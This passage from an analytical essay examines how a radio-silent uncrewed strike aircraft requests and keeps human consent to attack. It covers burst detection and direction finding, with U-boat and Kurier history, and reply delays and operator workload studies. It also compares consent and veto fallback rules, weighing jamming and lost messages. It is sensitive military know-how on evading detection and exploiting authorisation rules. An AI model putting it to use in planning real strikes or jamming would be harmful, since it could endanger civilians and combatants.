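Woodring notes that detecting a signal can help an enemy learn that a platform exists, where it is, what it is and perhaps what the message contains. To shoot the aircraft down, the defenders need to know considerably more than that it exists.

Defenders who detect the request learn at least that something has transmitted and may be hostile, though it could also be a decoy, a civilian radio or one of their own units. They can then call crews to their posts and switch on radars that had been silent, and the launcher's crew can drive away or hide the vehicle. The alert can therefore defeat the mission even if the defenders never find the aircraft.

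A receiver with suitable antennas can also measure a bearing, the direction the signal came from. At 50 km, an error of two degrees puts the bearing line about 1.7 km to one side of the aircraft. A single bearing doesn't give the distance, and signal strength is a poor guide to it because a weak transmitter nearby can look like a strong one far away.

The defenders can locate the transmitter by crossing bearings from two or more places, or by comparing the times at which the burst reached different receivers. *Detection and Direction of Arrival Estimation of Weak Spread Spectrum Signals* describes the timing method and treats locating a hidden signal as a separate task from detecting it. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so the timing method needs receivers whose clocks agree very closely. Several receivers must also pick up the same burst, and a burst that is weak or directional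 enough may reach only one of them.

Even a perfect position goes out of date quickly. At 240 metres per second the aircraft covers more than 14 km in the next minute, and the defenders don't know which way it has turned. A missile crew normally needs a track, which is a series of positions recent and accurate enough to predict where the aircraft will be. A sensor must then keep following the aircraft until the missile's own seeker can take over. One 8-millisecond burst gives only one position, and the aircraft's shape and materials still make it hard for radar to obtain more.

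An intercept can, however, make the radar's search easier. If a bearing is good to two degrees either way, the radar has to search only a ninetieth of the full circle. If it could put all its effort into that wedge and combine the echoes perfectly, it would collect 90 times as much energy from there. Because of the fourth-power law, its detection range would triple, from 30 km to about 92 km in the earlier illustration. That is an upper limit, since many real radars can't stop rotating and none combines echoes perfectly over long periods. Still, a bearing too rough to aim a missile can be useful to a defender.

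### German U-boats and the limits of short signals

The best-documented use of direction finding against short radio transmissions was in the Second World War. German U-boats had to report to headquarters so that it could direct group attacks on convoys. The Allies located many of these transmissions with high-frequency direction finding (HF/DF, or "huff-duff").

From early in the war, the Germans used codebooks to shorten their reports. Cipher Machines and Cryptology's *Kurzsignale on German U-boats* reconstructs a report that announces a convoy of 16 to 20 steamships, gives its grid square and identifies the U-boat. The codebook reduced the report to a few groups of letters, which the crew enciphered on an Enigma machine. A skilled operator could then send it by hand in about 20 seconds. The content is similar to that of a coded weapons request, and both can quickly convey only what the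 codebook has an entry for.

A twenty-second transmission was not short enough to escape direction finding. Bauer (2004), in *HF/DF An Allied Weapon against German U-Boats 1939-1945*, describes two British direction-finding sets that escort ships carried. The operator of the FH 3 turned a coil by hand to find the signal's direction, while the FH 4, which entered service in 1943, immediately displayed the bearing on a screen. The FH 3 remained the mainstay until the second half of 1944, so even a hand-operated set was evidently fast enough much of the time.

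On both sets, the ship's metal structure could throw a bearing off by 20 degrees or more, and crews needed correction charts for each frequency to reduce the error to three to five degrees. Each set could also monitor only one frequency at a time. The British coped with this because U-boats nearly always tuned exactly to the frequency of their shore station, which the Allies knew. Bauer attributes much of the Allies' success to this habit. Because the listeners already knew where to tune, keeping a signal short gave a U-boat much less protection.

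The Allies built a network of direction-finding stations on land. In January 1941, seven stations in the Atlantic area were taking bearings independently, according to ibiblio's *U-Boat Communications and U.S. Navy Communications Intelligence*, a declassified Navy history. By the end of the war, more than forty American, British and Canadian stations were contributing. When one station found a signal, a "tip-off" system alerted all the others at once, so a U-boat's message had to end before they could tune in.

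The fixes from these bearings were often poor. A German order of 10 August 1943, which the Navy history quotes, put the error at 50 to 60 miles, but warned that the danger had become more serious because Allied aircraft could fly to the area and find the U-boat with radar. A fix only had to be accurate enough to bring an aircraft within radar range.

The same order required U-boats to stay submerged for several hours after transmitting if there was a danger of surprise. An aircraft can also turn away after requesting consent, but doing so uses up its decision window and may lose the target. The order also required crews to send their reports when the enemy had already sighted or attacked them, since they had little left to hide. Likewise, once a defender's radar is tracking an aircraft, a radio burst adds much less to the danger.

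Bauer estimates that HF/DF was directly or indirectly connected with about 24% of U-boat losses, but acknowledges that some sources put the share much lower. Radar, broken codes and other factors also contributed to many of these sinkings, so the figure doesn't show what share of the losses happened because U-boats transmitted.

The Germans also tried to make their frequencies harder to predict. From October 1943, some U-boats could transmit on any of ten channels above or below a standard frequency, but this hardly troubled the Allies. In January 1945 the Germans greatly increased the number of possible frequencies and sent the choice in code. This didn't require shorter messages, and after that the Allied stations had "only mediocre success", according to the Navy history.

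### Kurier and what came after it

Kurier, which the German navy began testing in August 1944, shortened the transmission itself. The operator set the message in advance on a drum with 85 movable metal fingers. An arm then swept past them once, sending a one-millisecond pulse for each finger left in place. According to files that Erskine collected for *Das Kurzsignalverfahren Kurier*, the start pulses lasted 97 milliseconds, the pause after them 20, and the message up to 337. The whole transmission lasted at most 454 milliseconds and carried no more than seven letters.

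The start pulses and the pause, which the receiving station needed, took up about a quarter of that time. The start pulses set a drum of light-sensitive paper turning, and the equipment then recorded the message on it as a line of marks. If the start pulses failed to trigger the recorder, the message was lost. The Germans also had to shorten weather reports from the 23 or 24 letters of the older code to seven. *"Kurier" System of U-Boat Communication* (U.S. Naval Technical Mission in Europe, 1945) describes a sender that came from a U-boat in Bergen. Its operators repeated a transmission only when atmospheric conditions were extremely bad.

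The Allies never obtained a bearing on a Kurier signal. The Navy history concludes that if the system had entered full service, the direction-finding organisation would have been "rendered helpless" until it had new equipment. Blois (1947), in *The Kurier problem*, an internal US Navy memorandum, reports that the British intercepted the first signals and that the Allies understood the essentials of the system by 13 December 1944. Picking up the messages was laborious, but the Allies could do it because they knew the German frequency schedule. Blois thought that if the Germans had switched to secret frequencies, both interception and direction finding would have been hopeless.

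This is strong evidence that a sudden reduction in burst length can defeat equipment designed for longer signals, but weaker evidence of how Kurier would have performed in regular use. Only about a dozen U-boats had the system, it was still being tested, and the war ended before either side could adapt to the other. The Navy did not find an answer quickly after the war. Bell Telephone Laboratories compared methods in 1945 using stations in New Jersey and Maryland, and one promising approach measured the difference in a signal's arrival times. A later project to build an automatic system lapsed. In November 1947 Blois wrote that the Navy was not significantly better equipped to deal with Kurier than it had been in January 1945.

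The eventual solution was to record the radio band and work out the bearing afterwards, so the operator no longer had to react during the transmission. The US Navy's network for this, called Boresight, was fully operational by 1960, according to Station HYPO's *Early Direction Finding* (2019). During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, its stations tracked nearly all Soviet submarines at sea by their burst transmissions. *The "Lost" Pacific Beach Detection, Winter 60-61?* (Rule, 2014) quotes a National Security Archive account that the Americans could not decipher these messages but could identify where they came from.

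Burst transmission went from defeating direction finders to giving submarines away in less than twenty years. A modern air force whose bursts have escaped detection in the past can't be sure that they still do, because a defender who has learned to detect them has good reason to keep that secret.

The submarines were much slower than an aircraft, however. Suppose a network takes ten minutes to work out a position from a recorded burst. In that time, a submarine travelling at ten knots moves about 3 km, and a ship or patrol aircraft can still search for it there. An aircraft flying at 240 metres per second covers 144 km and may already have left the defended area. The defenders can use the aircraft's burst against it only if they start a radar search within a minute or two of the intercept, while the aircraft is still close to the target and perhaps waiting for a reply.

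## Reply delay and how long consent stays valid

An aircraft flying towards its target at 240 metres per second gets 2.4 km closer for every ten seconds it waits for a reply. The radio links cause some of the delay, but the person at the other end usually causes more.

### A latency budget

The table divides the wait into steps, with illustrative figures for an aircraft that sends a 50-kilobyte image over the slow link from the earlier example.

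| Step | Time |
|---|---:|
| Building and sending the request | 7 s |
| Travel to the operator by relay or satellite | 1 s |
| Decoding, routing and display | 3 s |
| Waiting for the operator's attention | 5 s |
| The operator's judgement | 20 s |
| Reply, including its travel and a check that it is genuine | 3 s |
| Weapon preparation | 4 s |
| Total | 43 s |

Reply latency covers the first 39 seconds. Preparing the weapon takes the last four, unless the aircraft has already armed it while waiting.

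Distance adds very little to the reply delay. Radio waves travel about 300,000 km a second, so they reach a relay aircraft 200 km away in less than a thousandth of a second. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 km above the equator, and the trip up and back down takes about a quarter of a second. A message relayed through two such satellites in turn takes about half a second.

Equipment can add much more delay. Many military networks share a frequency by giving each radio a turn to transmit. If an aircraft's turn comes every 12 seconds, its request waits six seconds on average before it is sent. The table does not include this wait.

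In the base case, the total is 43 seconds, which leaves about 19 seconds of the 62-second decision window. After those 43 seconds, the aircraft has flown just over 10 km and is 29.7 km from the target. It made its request from outside the target radar's 30 km detection range and is just inside that range when it can fire.

Now suppose the operator has just begun a 30-second review of another aircraft's request. The total rises to 73 seconds, and by the time the weapon is ready, the aircraft is about 2.5 km past its last release point. If sending, travel, processing and the reply took no time, the total would fall by 14 seconds to 59, and the aircraft could fire with three seconds left. Any real improvement to the links would save less than those 14 seconds.

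When haze shortens the window to 21 seconds, the operator's judgement alone takes nearly all of it, so a request makes sense only if the operator can decide much faster. The window is 312 seconds when another aircraft identifies the target from 100 km away, which leaves time for eight 30-second reviews before this one.

If the aircraft sends a coded report first, and the operator takes five seconds to read it and ask for the picture, the total is about 56 seconds on the same figures, which leaves a margin of six seconds.

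### Listening without transmitting

The aircraft may need to transmit only once, because it can listen for the answer without revealing itself. The operator's station can repeat the reply until the window closes without adding to the aircraft's risk. If each copy independently has a 50% chance of getting through, five copies give a 97% chance that at least one arrives.

The reply can also be much longer than the request. An operator can attach conditions to an approval, or send the positions of friendly forces, without making the requesting aircraft transmit more. The station that sends the reply reveals itself, which matters more if it is a nearby fighter than if it is a satellite.

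A directional antenna also makes the reply easier to receive, because it collects more of the signal and less interference. In a steep turn, though, the aircraft's own wing or body may block the signal. Turning away from the defences straight after the request might therefore protect the aircraft but cause it to miss the reply.

Jamming threatens the reply more than the request, because a jammer has to overpower the signal at the receiver, and the aircraft's receiver is close to the defenders while the operator's is usually far away. At the distances used earlier, 30 km to the defenders and 200 km to the relay, the signal from a jammer as powerful as the relay arrives at the aircraft 44 times stronger than the relay's. If the aircraft's antenna picks up only a thousandth as much from the jammer's direction as from the relay's, the reply is about 22 times stronger than the jamming. Repeating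 the reply helps little against a jammer that never stops, because all the copies tend to fail together.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how people should direct military robots, argues that requiring an operator to observe constantly and intervene immediately gives an enemy more opportunities for electronic attack. A single request and reply offers fewer opportunities than a permanent link, but the strike then depends on a few seconds of good reception.

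The aircraft also needs to know that the reply is genuine. An enemy could forge a refusal, or record a real approval and play it back when the aircraft is looking at something else. The usual protection against forgery is a code that only someone with a secret key can compute from the message. A 128-bit code takes two milliseconds to send over the slow link. To stop an enemy from reusing an old reply, the message must specify which request it answers and when the approval ends. The aircraft can use its own clock to measure that time from when it sent the request, so it doesn't depend on satellite navigation signals, which the defenders may be jamming.

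The operator cannot tell whether the answer has reached the aircraft. To acknowledge it, the aircraft would have to transmit another burst, more than 9 km closer to the target than the first. That acknowledgement could also be lost, and the aircraft could not detect the loss without a further reply. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem. If a link can lose messages, no fixed number of them can make both sides certain that they agree.

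Putting an expiry time on consent solves most of the practical problem of not knowing whether the aircraft received it. Until that time, the operator has to assume it did and keep friendly forces clear of the target. Afterward, the operator knows that the aircraft has either fired or lost its permission to fire.

### Waiting for the operator's attention

In 1996 the U.S. Air Force Scientific Advisory Board found that work on uncrewed aircraft had put too little emphasis on the people who would control them, and that methods for dividing tasks between people and automation were particularly weak. Researchers have since measured some of the resulting delays.

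In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), 12 people, nine of them officers or officer trainees, supervised simulated attacks on air defences. Each person supervised four aircraft in two 30-minute sessions. The aircraft flew themselves, while the operators changed the aircraft's plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, armed and fired the weapons.

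The operators spent an average of 81.5 seconds solving problems after selecting the aircraft concerned. Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds while the operator finished with another one, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed they needed anything. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

These times don't carry over directly to a 62-second window. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, and only three people tried each version of the software. Many of the unnoticed problems also gave little warning, such as an aircraft left circling because the operator had forgotten to fire. A request for consent would normally come with an alert, so operators should attend to it sooner. But an operator who has heard nothing from an aircraft for an hour must first work out what it is doing and why, and the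 experiment could not measure that step separately.

Cummings and Mitchell also corrected a standard formula for the number of vehicles one person can handle. With waiting included, it becomes:

vehicles per operator = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can manage without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. For example, if each aircraft can manage alone for 300 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one operator could handle 16 aircraft if there were no waiting. An average wait of 30 seconds reduces that to seven. In the experiment, including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

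The formula treats waiting as a loss of efficiency, but an aircraft that waits too long for consent loses its chance to strike. How often requests coincide is then what matters. Suppose four aircraft share an operator and each request takes 30 seconds to review. If each aircraft makes one request at a random moment during an hour, the other three keep the operator busy for 2.5% of the time. If they all make their requests within the same five minutes, the other three keep the operator busy for 30% of that time. A commander may well want several air defence sites attacked together so that they can't cover for one another, which would also bring the requests closer together.

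The number of vehicles one person can handle also depends on the task. A review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, cites an experiment in which one person could handle up to 12 Tomahawk cruise missiles, which needed human decisions only about the mission as a whole. The estimate for uncrewed combat aircraft attacking air defences was five.

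*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes a simulation in which 42 US Navy participants redirected Tomahawk missiles in flight while also receiving questions in a chat window. Participants were repeatedly told that redirecting missiles came first and that the questions were the least important task, but many left urgent retargeting waiting while they answered all their messages.

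Cummings counted a participant as "chatty" if they were still answering messages ten seconds after an alert to redirect a missile. Chattiness had a modest negative correlation with performance (about −0.29), but Cummings had not planned this analysis and called it exploratory. Still, a ten-second lapse would use up more than half of the 19 spare seconds in the base case. Cummings suggested software to hold back less urgent messages until the operator had finished a critical task.

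Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the US Air Force's acquisition office, has raised the same worry about the service's Collaborative Combat Aircraft. "I think we risk drowning people in the data," he said on 1 December of connecting pilots to all the available sensors (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). He wants decisions about what to shoot to be largely intuitive for the person making them, and doubts that the technology is ready if they are not.

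The Air Force has not decided how many of these aircraft one pilot will control, but past proposals range from three to eight. If each aircraft needs a 30-second review in the same five minutes, three take up 30% of the pilot's time and eight take up 80%, not counting the work of flying the fighter. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. An aircraft that keeps silent adds almost no data to the pilot's displays until it makes its request, but the pilot may then overlook the request among everything else shown there.

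### Consent, veto and time pressure

*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared an approval rule with a veto rule, which seems to relieve the operator because the aircraft can go ahead without an answer. Participants supervised up to four simulated aircraft. According to the review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, they performed better, understood the situation better and trusted the system more when the automation had to wait for their approval than when it acted unless they rejected its plan in time.

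The veto did better in other experiments. The review cites earlier work by Cummings and Mitchell in which a veto improved performance at scheduling and carrying out tasks. In their 2008 experiment, the version that armed and fired automatically after a 30-second veto period also lost the least capacity to waiting. The results are compatible if a veto saves the operator work but also makes it easier to stop paying attention.

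The review cites the US Army's Patriot missile system in the Iraq war as an example of what can then go wrong. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The operators had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, but their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training on a very complex system. Better displays might have helped them more than extra time.

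People can also give consent without thinking. The review describes a 2006 test of uncrewed combat aircraft in which operators had become used to accepting "the usually correct proposals" and attacked more non-targets when automation was higher. Psychologists call this tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice automation bias.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how 236 US Army cadets at West Point respond to advice. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. When the AI's advice was wrong and the cadets could check it against the picture, their chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3%, as estimated with a statistical model. The figure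 for civilians of similar age and education was 18.2%.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%).

Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, which would make distrust a bigger problem than overreliance. That figure is probably too high. It is based on 516 trials, which is roughly the number of easier trials in which cadets received any AI advice (236 cadets had five easier trials each, and about four-ninths of those came with AI advice). If the count includes all of those trials, the 44.4% includes trials in which cadets were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer.

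The cadets also had an advantage because they had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. The operator of a silent aircraft normally sees the software's identification along with the picture, and in a coded report sees only the identification. Showing the picture for a few seconds before the identification would make the operator's situation more like the cadets', but it would use some of the spare time and might not work as well under the stress of a real attack.

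The harder trials also hid more of the aircraft from the cadets, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. Studies from other fields come closer to isolating it, with mixed results. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI help. In 38 of them, about 7%, wrong advice led the pathologist to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure didn't change that rate but made the errors worse. By contrast, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people relied on automation more often under time pressure.

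Advice can do harm even when it contains no information. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which a robot gave people random advice on whether simulated figures were enemies or civilian allies. Accuracy fell by about 20% in both. People were less willing to change their minds when they had first judged a figure to be a civilian than when they had judged it to be an enemy, so bad advice was more likely to stop an attack than to start one.

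ARI, an American advocacy group, has proposed giving people at least five seconds for such decisions, based partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal understanding of the situation, and their understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction*, military participants playing drone operators had 15 seconds to decide on an attack under low time pressure and four under high time pressure.

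By these standards, the 20 seconds in the budget are more than enough time to recognise a vehicle in a picture, but may be too few if the operator also has to find out where friendly forces are or ask a lawyer whether the rules of engagement allow the strike.

### How consent goes out of date

The operator approves what the picture shows, and the picture is at least 43 seconds old when the weapon is ready. In that time, a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels about 645 metres. The aircraft can correct for this if its sensors keep following the vehicle, but its surroundings by then may be quite different from those the operator saw.

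Other people can also arrive. The full image in the earlier example covers a square 250 metres on each side, so a car at the same speed could drive from the edge to the centre in eight seconds. The cropped picture covers 40 metres on each side, so a person could walk from its edge to the launcher in about 13 seconds. The operator might have refused the strike if the car or the person had been in the picture.

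The weapon's own flight adds to the delay. From 29.7 km away, a glide bomb averaging 250 metres per second takes about two minutes to arrive, and the vehicle could travel another 1.8 km in that time. A missile averaging 900 metres per second takes about 33 seconds. The operator can still intervene after release if the weapon accepts new instructions in flight, as the newer Tomahawk does. Otherwise, the conditions at release have to allow for what could change before impact.

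A simple time limit on consent guards against some of these changes, but it is easy to set badly. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) simulated a group of air and ground robots that needed a supervisor's authorisation to respond to an intruder. It delayed the authorisation by 0, 5, 10 or 20 seconds after the first confirmed threat and ran each case 20 times. The system released the mission in every run with a delay of up to 10 seconds, but in none with a delay of 20 seconds.

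A camera could reconfirm the threat only while the intruder crossed its field of view, which took about 8.5 seconds. The evidence had expired by the time the slowest authorisation arrived. The authorisation stayed valid for 15 seconds, but no new confirmation came in that time. The researchers intended the system to work this way. They concluded that designers should base how long evidence stays valid on how much time people are expected to need, as well as on how often the sensors report.

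The same mistake would be more harmful for a silent aircraft. If its software discarded an identification after 30 seconds, the 43-second exchange would always fail, and the aircraft would have exposed itself for nothing. A limit of several minutes would avoid that, but the aircraft could then fire based on a picture that no longer resembled the target area.

### Which changes should cancel a yes

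A more precise approach ties permission to the evidence behind it. The independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposed this in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Oktenli's example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. It loses its permission to attack when its datalink drops and its navigation and sensors become unreliable. If the software restores full permission as soon as one good position update arrives or the link briefly returns, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by switching a jammer on and off.

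Oktenli therefore proposes that permission shrink immediately and return slowly. Recovery could require good evidence over a sustained period, confirmation from an independent source, new input from the operator or a combination of these. Thermostats use a similar method, called hysteresis. A heater that comes on at 19 degrees and goes off at 21 doesn't keep switching as the temperature wavers around 20.

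The proposal also covers changes between authorisation and firing. If the sensor frame, target track, navigation solution, software version or policy changes, the old authorisation should not simply carry over. Taken literally, this would cancel every yes, because a camera produces new frames many times a second. Someone has to decide in advance which changes matter, and Oktenli thinks the answer should vary with the weapon and the mission. For a strike on a mobile launcher, the conditions might look like this:

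| Change after the operator says yes | Possible rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The launcher moves, and the sensors follow it without a break | Keep the yes within an area the operator has set | It is the same vehicle, but it could stop beside a school |
| The sensors lose the launcher, then find a similar vehicle | Cancel | It could be a different vehicle |
| A person or another vehicle comes close | Cancel | The operator did not weigh the risk to them |
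| A closer look lowers confidence in the identification | Cancel below a set level | The operator relied on stronger evidence |
| The aircraft becomes unsure of its own position | Cancel if the weapon depends on it | The weapon could hit the wrong place |
| The aircraft has to use a larger weapon | Cancel | The blast would reach farther |
| The time limit passes | Cancel | Facts outside the sensors' view may have changed |

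The aircraft can check most of these conditions by itself, but it won't cancel the strike for a bus that its software cannot recognise.

The operator may have to broadcast a cancellation because of something the aircraft can't detect, such as a new order from headquarters. If a jammer blocks the cancellation, the aircraft receives nothing, just as it would if the operator hadn't sent one. A regular signal from the operator's station would help, because its loss would indicate that a cancellation might not get through. The aircraft could then treat the consent as expired sooner.

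Each condition makes a mistaken strike less likely, but also makes the aircraft more likely to have to transmit again. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires this kind of caution. As Oktenli describes it, a system that can't complete an attack within its limits of time and place should stop or get further input from the operator. The enemy may also learn the conditions and exploit them, for example by parking civilian vehicles beside launchers.

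Oktenli considers a similar objection, that if jamming removes a weapon's permission to fire, an enemy could protect itself by jamming all the time. Oktenli proposes removing only the permissions whose evidence has failed. A weapon that may no longer attack could still navigate, follow the target or move to a better position. Attacks on some types of target might also remain permitted if several independent onboard sensors agreed. This reduces what the enemy gains from jamming, but the launcher may still survive.

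Slow recovery matters most when the window is short. Suppose the operator's approval arrives just as the launcher passes behind a building for four seconds, and the rule then requires five seconds of steady tracking. The aircraft has used nine of its 19 spare seconds but can still fire. If it needs new approval from the operator, the exchange takes about 39 seconds, and the aircraft misses its chance. It seems reasonable to let the aircraft restore the approval by itself after a brief loss of sight if the vehicle reappears where its speed and direction would put it and no similar vehicle is nearby. If a bus has pulled up beside the launcher in the meantime, the operator has not approved that strike, however clear the new picture is.

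## What the aircraft does if no reply comes

In the base case, the aircraft can listen for about 19 seconds after the reply is due and still have time to prepare the weapon. At that point it is 26 km from the target, inside the radar's 30 km detection range, and needs a preset rule for what to do next.

The aircraft usually cannot determine why no reply has come. The request may not have reached the operator, the operator may still be studying it, or a jammer or the aircraft's own wing may have blocked the reply. The operator's station can narrow this down by sending an automatic receipt as soon as the request arrives. If the aircraft gets only the receipt, either the operator has not yet replied or the reply did not get through. If it gets neither, the request may not have arrived, or jamming may be blocking everything the station sends.

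### What each choice costs

Commanders can choose from five main fallbacks. The table continues the base case, and all its figures are illustrative. In it, the aircraft turns at a 60-degree bank, so a half circle takes 44 seconds and has a radius of 3.4 km.

| Fallback | Extra flying | Exposure | What happens to the target | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abort and leave | None | About 75 s inside the 30 km circle | It survives unless something else can attack it | Sparing a target the operator would have approved |
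| Withdraw and ask again | 75 km, or about 5 minutes | A second approach and a second burst | It has 5 minutes to move | Mistaking another vehicle for the launcher |
| Wait nearby | 144 km for every 10 minutes | Continuous, and greatest side-on | The sensors may be able to follow it | Acting on a yes that no longer fits the scene |
| Switch to a pre-approved target 150 km away | 150 km, or about 10 minutes | Depends on the defences there | The launcher survives | Hitting a target that has changed since its approval |
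| Fire under a veto rule | None | About 83 s inside the 30 km circle | The aircraft attacks it | Hitting something the operator would have refused |

Aborting still puts the aircraft at risk. If the operator approves on time, the aircraft can fire at 29.7 km, turn, and leave the circle after about 44 seconds inside it. If it waits until 26 km without a reply, it spends 75 seconds inside. To stay outside the circle, it would have to start turning at 33.4 km, nearly 12 seconds before the reply is due. Even that assumes the radar sees the aircraft from the front, but turning exposes its side, which the same radar could detect from as far as 71 km in the earlier illustration.

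An aircraft that fires at the last possible moment spends only about eight seconds longer inside the circle than one that aborts, though it also has to open its bay doors. So once the window has nearly closed, the main reason to abort is that nobody has approved the strike, and the danger from the radar is a weak reason.

An abort also affects aircraft that were relying on the strike. In BAE's scenario, crewed Typhoons are already flying behind the uncrewed aircraft. If the uncrewed aircraft leaves in silence, the Typhoon crews won't know that the missile sites are still working. It could break silence again to warn them. Or commanders could agree beforehand that the Typhoons turn back unless they hear that the strike succeeded. This would apply a consent rule to the Typhoons too.

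The aircraft in the table asks again by flying out to 60 km, turning round and repeating its request at 40 km. By then, a launcher moving at the Scud's pace could be anywhere in an area of about 56 square kilometres. Asking again helps most when the first failure was bad luck. A jammer that blocked one reply will probably block the next unless the aircraft approaches from another direction or uses a different relay.

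Waiting nearby avoids the second burst, but it's hard to do without being seen. If the aircraft circles the launcher at 40 km, its camera stays within identification range, but its side always faces the radar. It could instead fly a long oval pointed at the radar, mostly showing its nose or tail. With straight legs of 20 km, it would still spend about a third of its time turning, and its sensors might not see backwards on the outward leg. The National Research Council's warning about loitering applies here. Waiting makes most sense when the aircraft has a receipt, because a late answer is still likely.

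An aircraft can attack a pre-approved target without asking for release. Commanders might choose a fixed radar or a bunker and check it shortly before take-off. But they have to approve it specifically as a fallback, because another aircraft may be attacking it, or friendly troops may be due to reach it, by the time the aircraft attacks.

Planners can combine these choices, with the aircraft's remaining fuel determining how far down the list it goes. On the table's figures, an aircraft with enough spare fuel to fly 300 km could ask again twice and still reach the alternative target. Each failed attempt also gives the defenders more time to react, so it may be wiser to allow only one more attempt even when there is fuel for two.

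### How a lost message changes the outcome

If no reply arrives, the aircraft doesn't strike under a consent rule, which requires the operator's approval, but does under a veto rule, which lets the strike proceed unless the operator refuses. When a reply does arrive, both rules give the same result.

| Operator's answer | Does it arrive? | Consent rule | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Strike | Strike |
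| Yes | No | No strike, against the operator's wishes | Strike |
| No | Yes | No strike | No strike |
| No | No | No strike | Strike, against the operator's wishes |

Suppose aircraft make 100 requests, the operator would refuse ten, and a fifth of the exchanges fail. Under the consent rule, the attackers miss 18 strikes that the operator wanted and carry out none that the operator didn't want. Under the veto rule, they miss none but carry out two that the operator would have stopped. The veto rule is preferable only if one unwanted strike is less than nine times as bad as one missed strike.

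More generally, if the operator would refuse a share q of the requests, the veto rule does less harm when:

harm of an unwanted strike ÷ harm of a missed strike < (1 − q) ÷ q

The share of messages that fail doesn't appear in this formula. If half the exchanges failed, the numbers would rise to 45 missed strikes and five unwanted ones, but the ratio would still be nine to one. A better radio link makes both rules safer but doesn't help commanders choose between them. That choice depends on how often the operator would refuse and how bad each error is. For a launcher alone in a desert, refusals may be rare, and a missed launcher may fire on a city. In a town, refusals are likely to be more common and a wrong strike more harmful.

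The formula assumes that messages fail at random, but an enemy can jam them deliberately. Jamming the reply saves the launcher under a consent rule but not under a veto rule, so a veto rule gives the enemy less reason to jam. However, it gives an enemy that wants the attackers to hit civilians or their own side a reason to jam refusals. The formula also counts every operator's answer as correct and treats an operator who is too busy to answer as a failed link, although under a veto rule that operator in effect approves every request.

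Under a simple veto rule, losing the request is worse than losing the reply, because the aircraft can then attack a target that no person has considered, whereas a lost reply means someone has at least seen the request. Commanders can guard against this by letting silence count as permission only after the aircraft has received a receipt. The receipt would be better evidence that a person had seen the request if the station sent it when the operator opened the message, since an automatic receipt shows only that a computer received it. Even then, the aircraft could attack despite a refusal if jamming began after the receipt and blocked the reply.

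### Bombers and cruise missiles with preset defaults

Air forces have used both kinds of default. From the late 1950s, the US Strategic Air Command could send nuclear bombers towards the Soviet Union on a warning of attack without committing the country to war. The crews flew to a set point outside Soviet airspace and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue and confirmed that it was genuine. The command called this "fail safe" and later "positive control". The rule let the bombers escape from their bases on a warning that might prove false, because a crew whose radio failed would turn back.

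An enemy could stop the attack by blocking the order, so the United States added more ways to send it, including a command post that it kept in the air around the clock from 1961 to 1990.

A silent aircraft is in a harder position than those bombers were. Their crews only had to listen for an order, so they didn't reveal themselves by asking for one. If no order came, they turned back outside the defences, which used fuel but put them in little danger. The crews already knew their targets, and the order settled whether to go to war, which didn't depend on anything they had just seen. An unwanted nuclear attack was also so much worse than a missed one that it was easy to choose a rule requiring consent. With a conventional strike on a launcher, the two errors are closer in seriousness.

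Storm Shadow, a British-French cruise missile with a range of more than 250 km, can abort its attack without a radio command. The original version accepts no instructions after launch. Near its target, it climbs, drops its nose cover and compares the image from its infrared camera with stored information about the target. If it can't find a match and the risk to the surroundings is high, it flies to a preset point and crashes there.

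A silent aircraft could use the same kind of rule, and jamming its radio would not defeat the rule. But the missile checks only whether it has found the target that a person chose before launch. This check doesn't determine whether a newly discovered vehicle is a proper target, which is the question the silent aircraft sends to its operator. A match also gives little information about what is nearby. And an abort loses one missile, whereas an aircraft has to survive the trip home.

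Since 2004, newer versions of the Tomahawk have had a two-way satellite link. According to the US Navy, controllers can redirect the missile in flight to any of 15 targets stored before launch or to new coordinates. It can also circle while it waits for instructions. If controllers send nothing, it continues to its original target and strikes it.

A person selects the Tomahawk's original target before launch, so the missile's default is to carry out a decision somebody has already made. There may be no such decision when a silent aircraft finds a new launcher and fires because nobody objected, which weakens the Tomahawk as a precedent for a veto rule. The missile also can't return to base, so it has to hit something or crash, while the aircraft can bring its weapon home. Of the five fallbacks, switching to a pre-approved target is the closest match to the Tomahawk. However, controllers have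 to reach the Tomahawk to change its target, while the silent aircraft would change its own target because it couldn't reach them.

### What US policy requires

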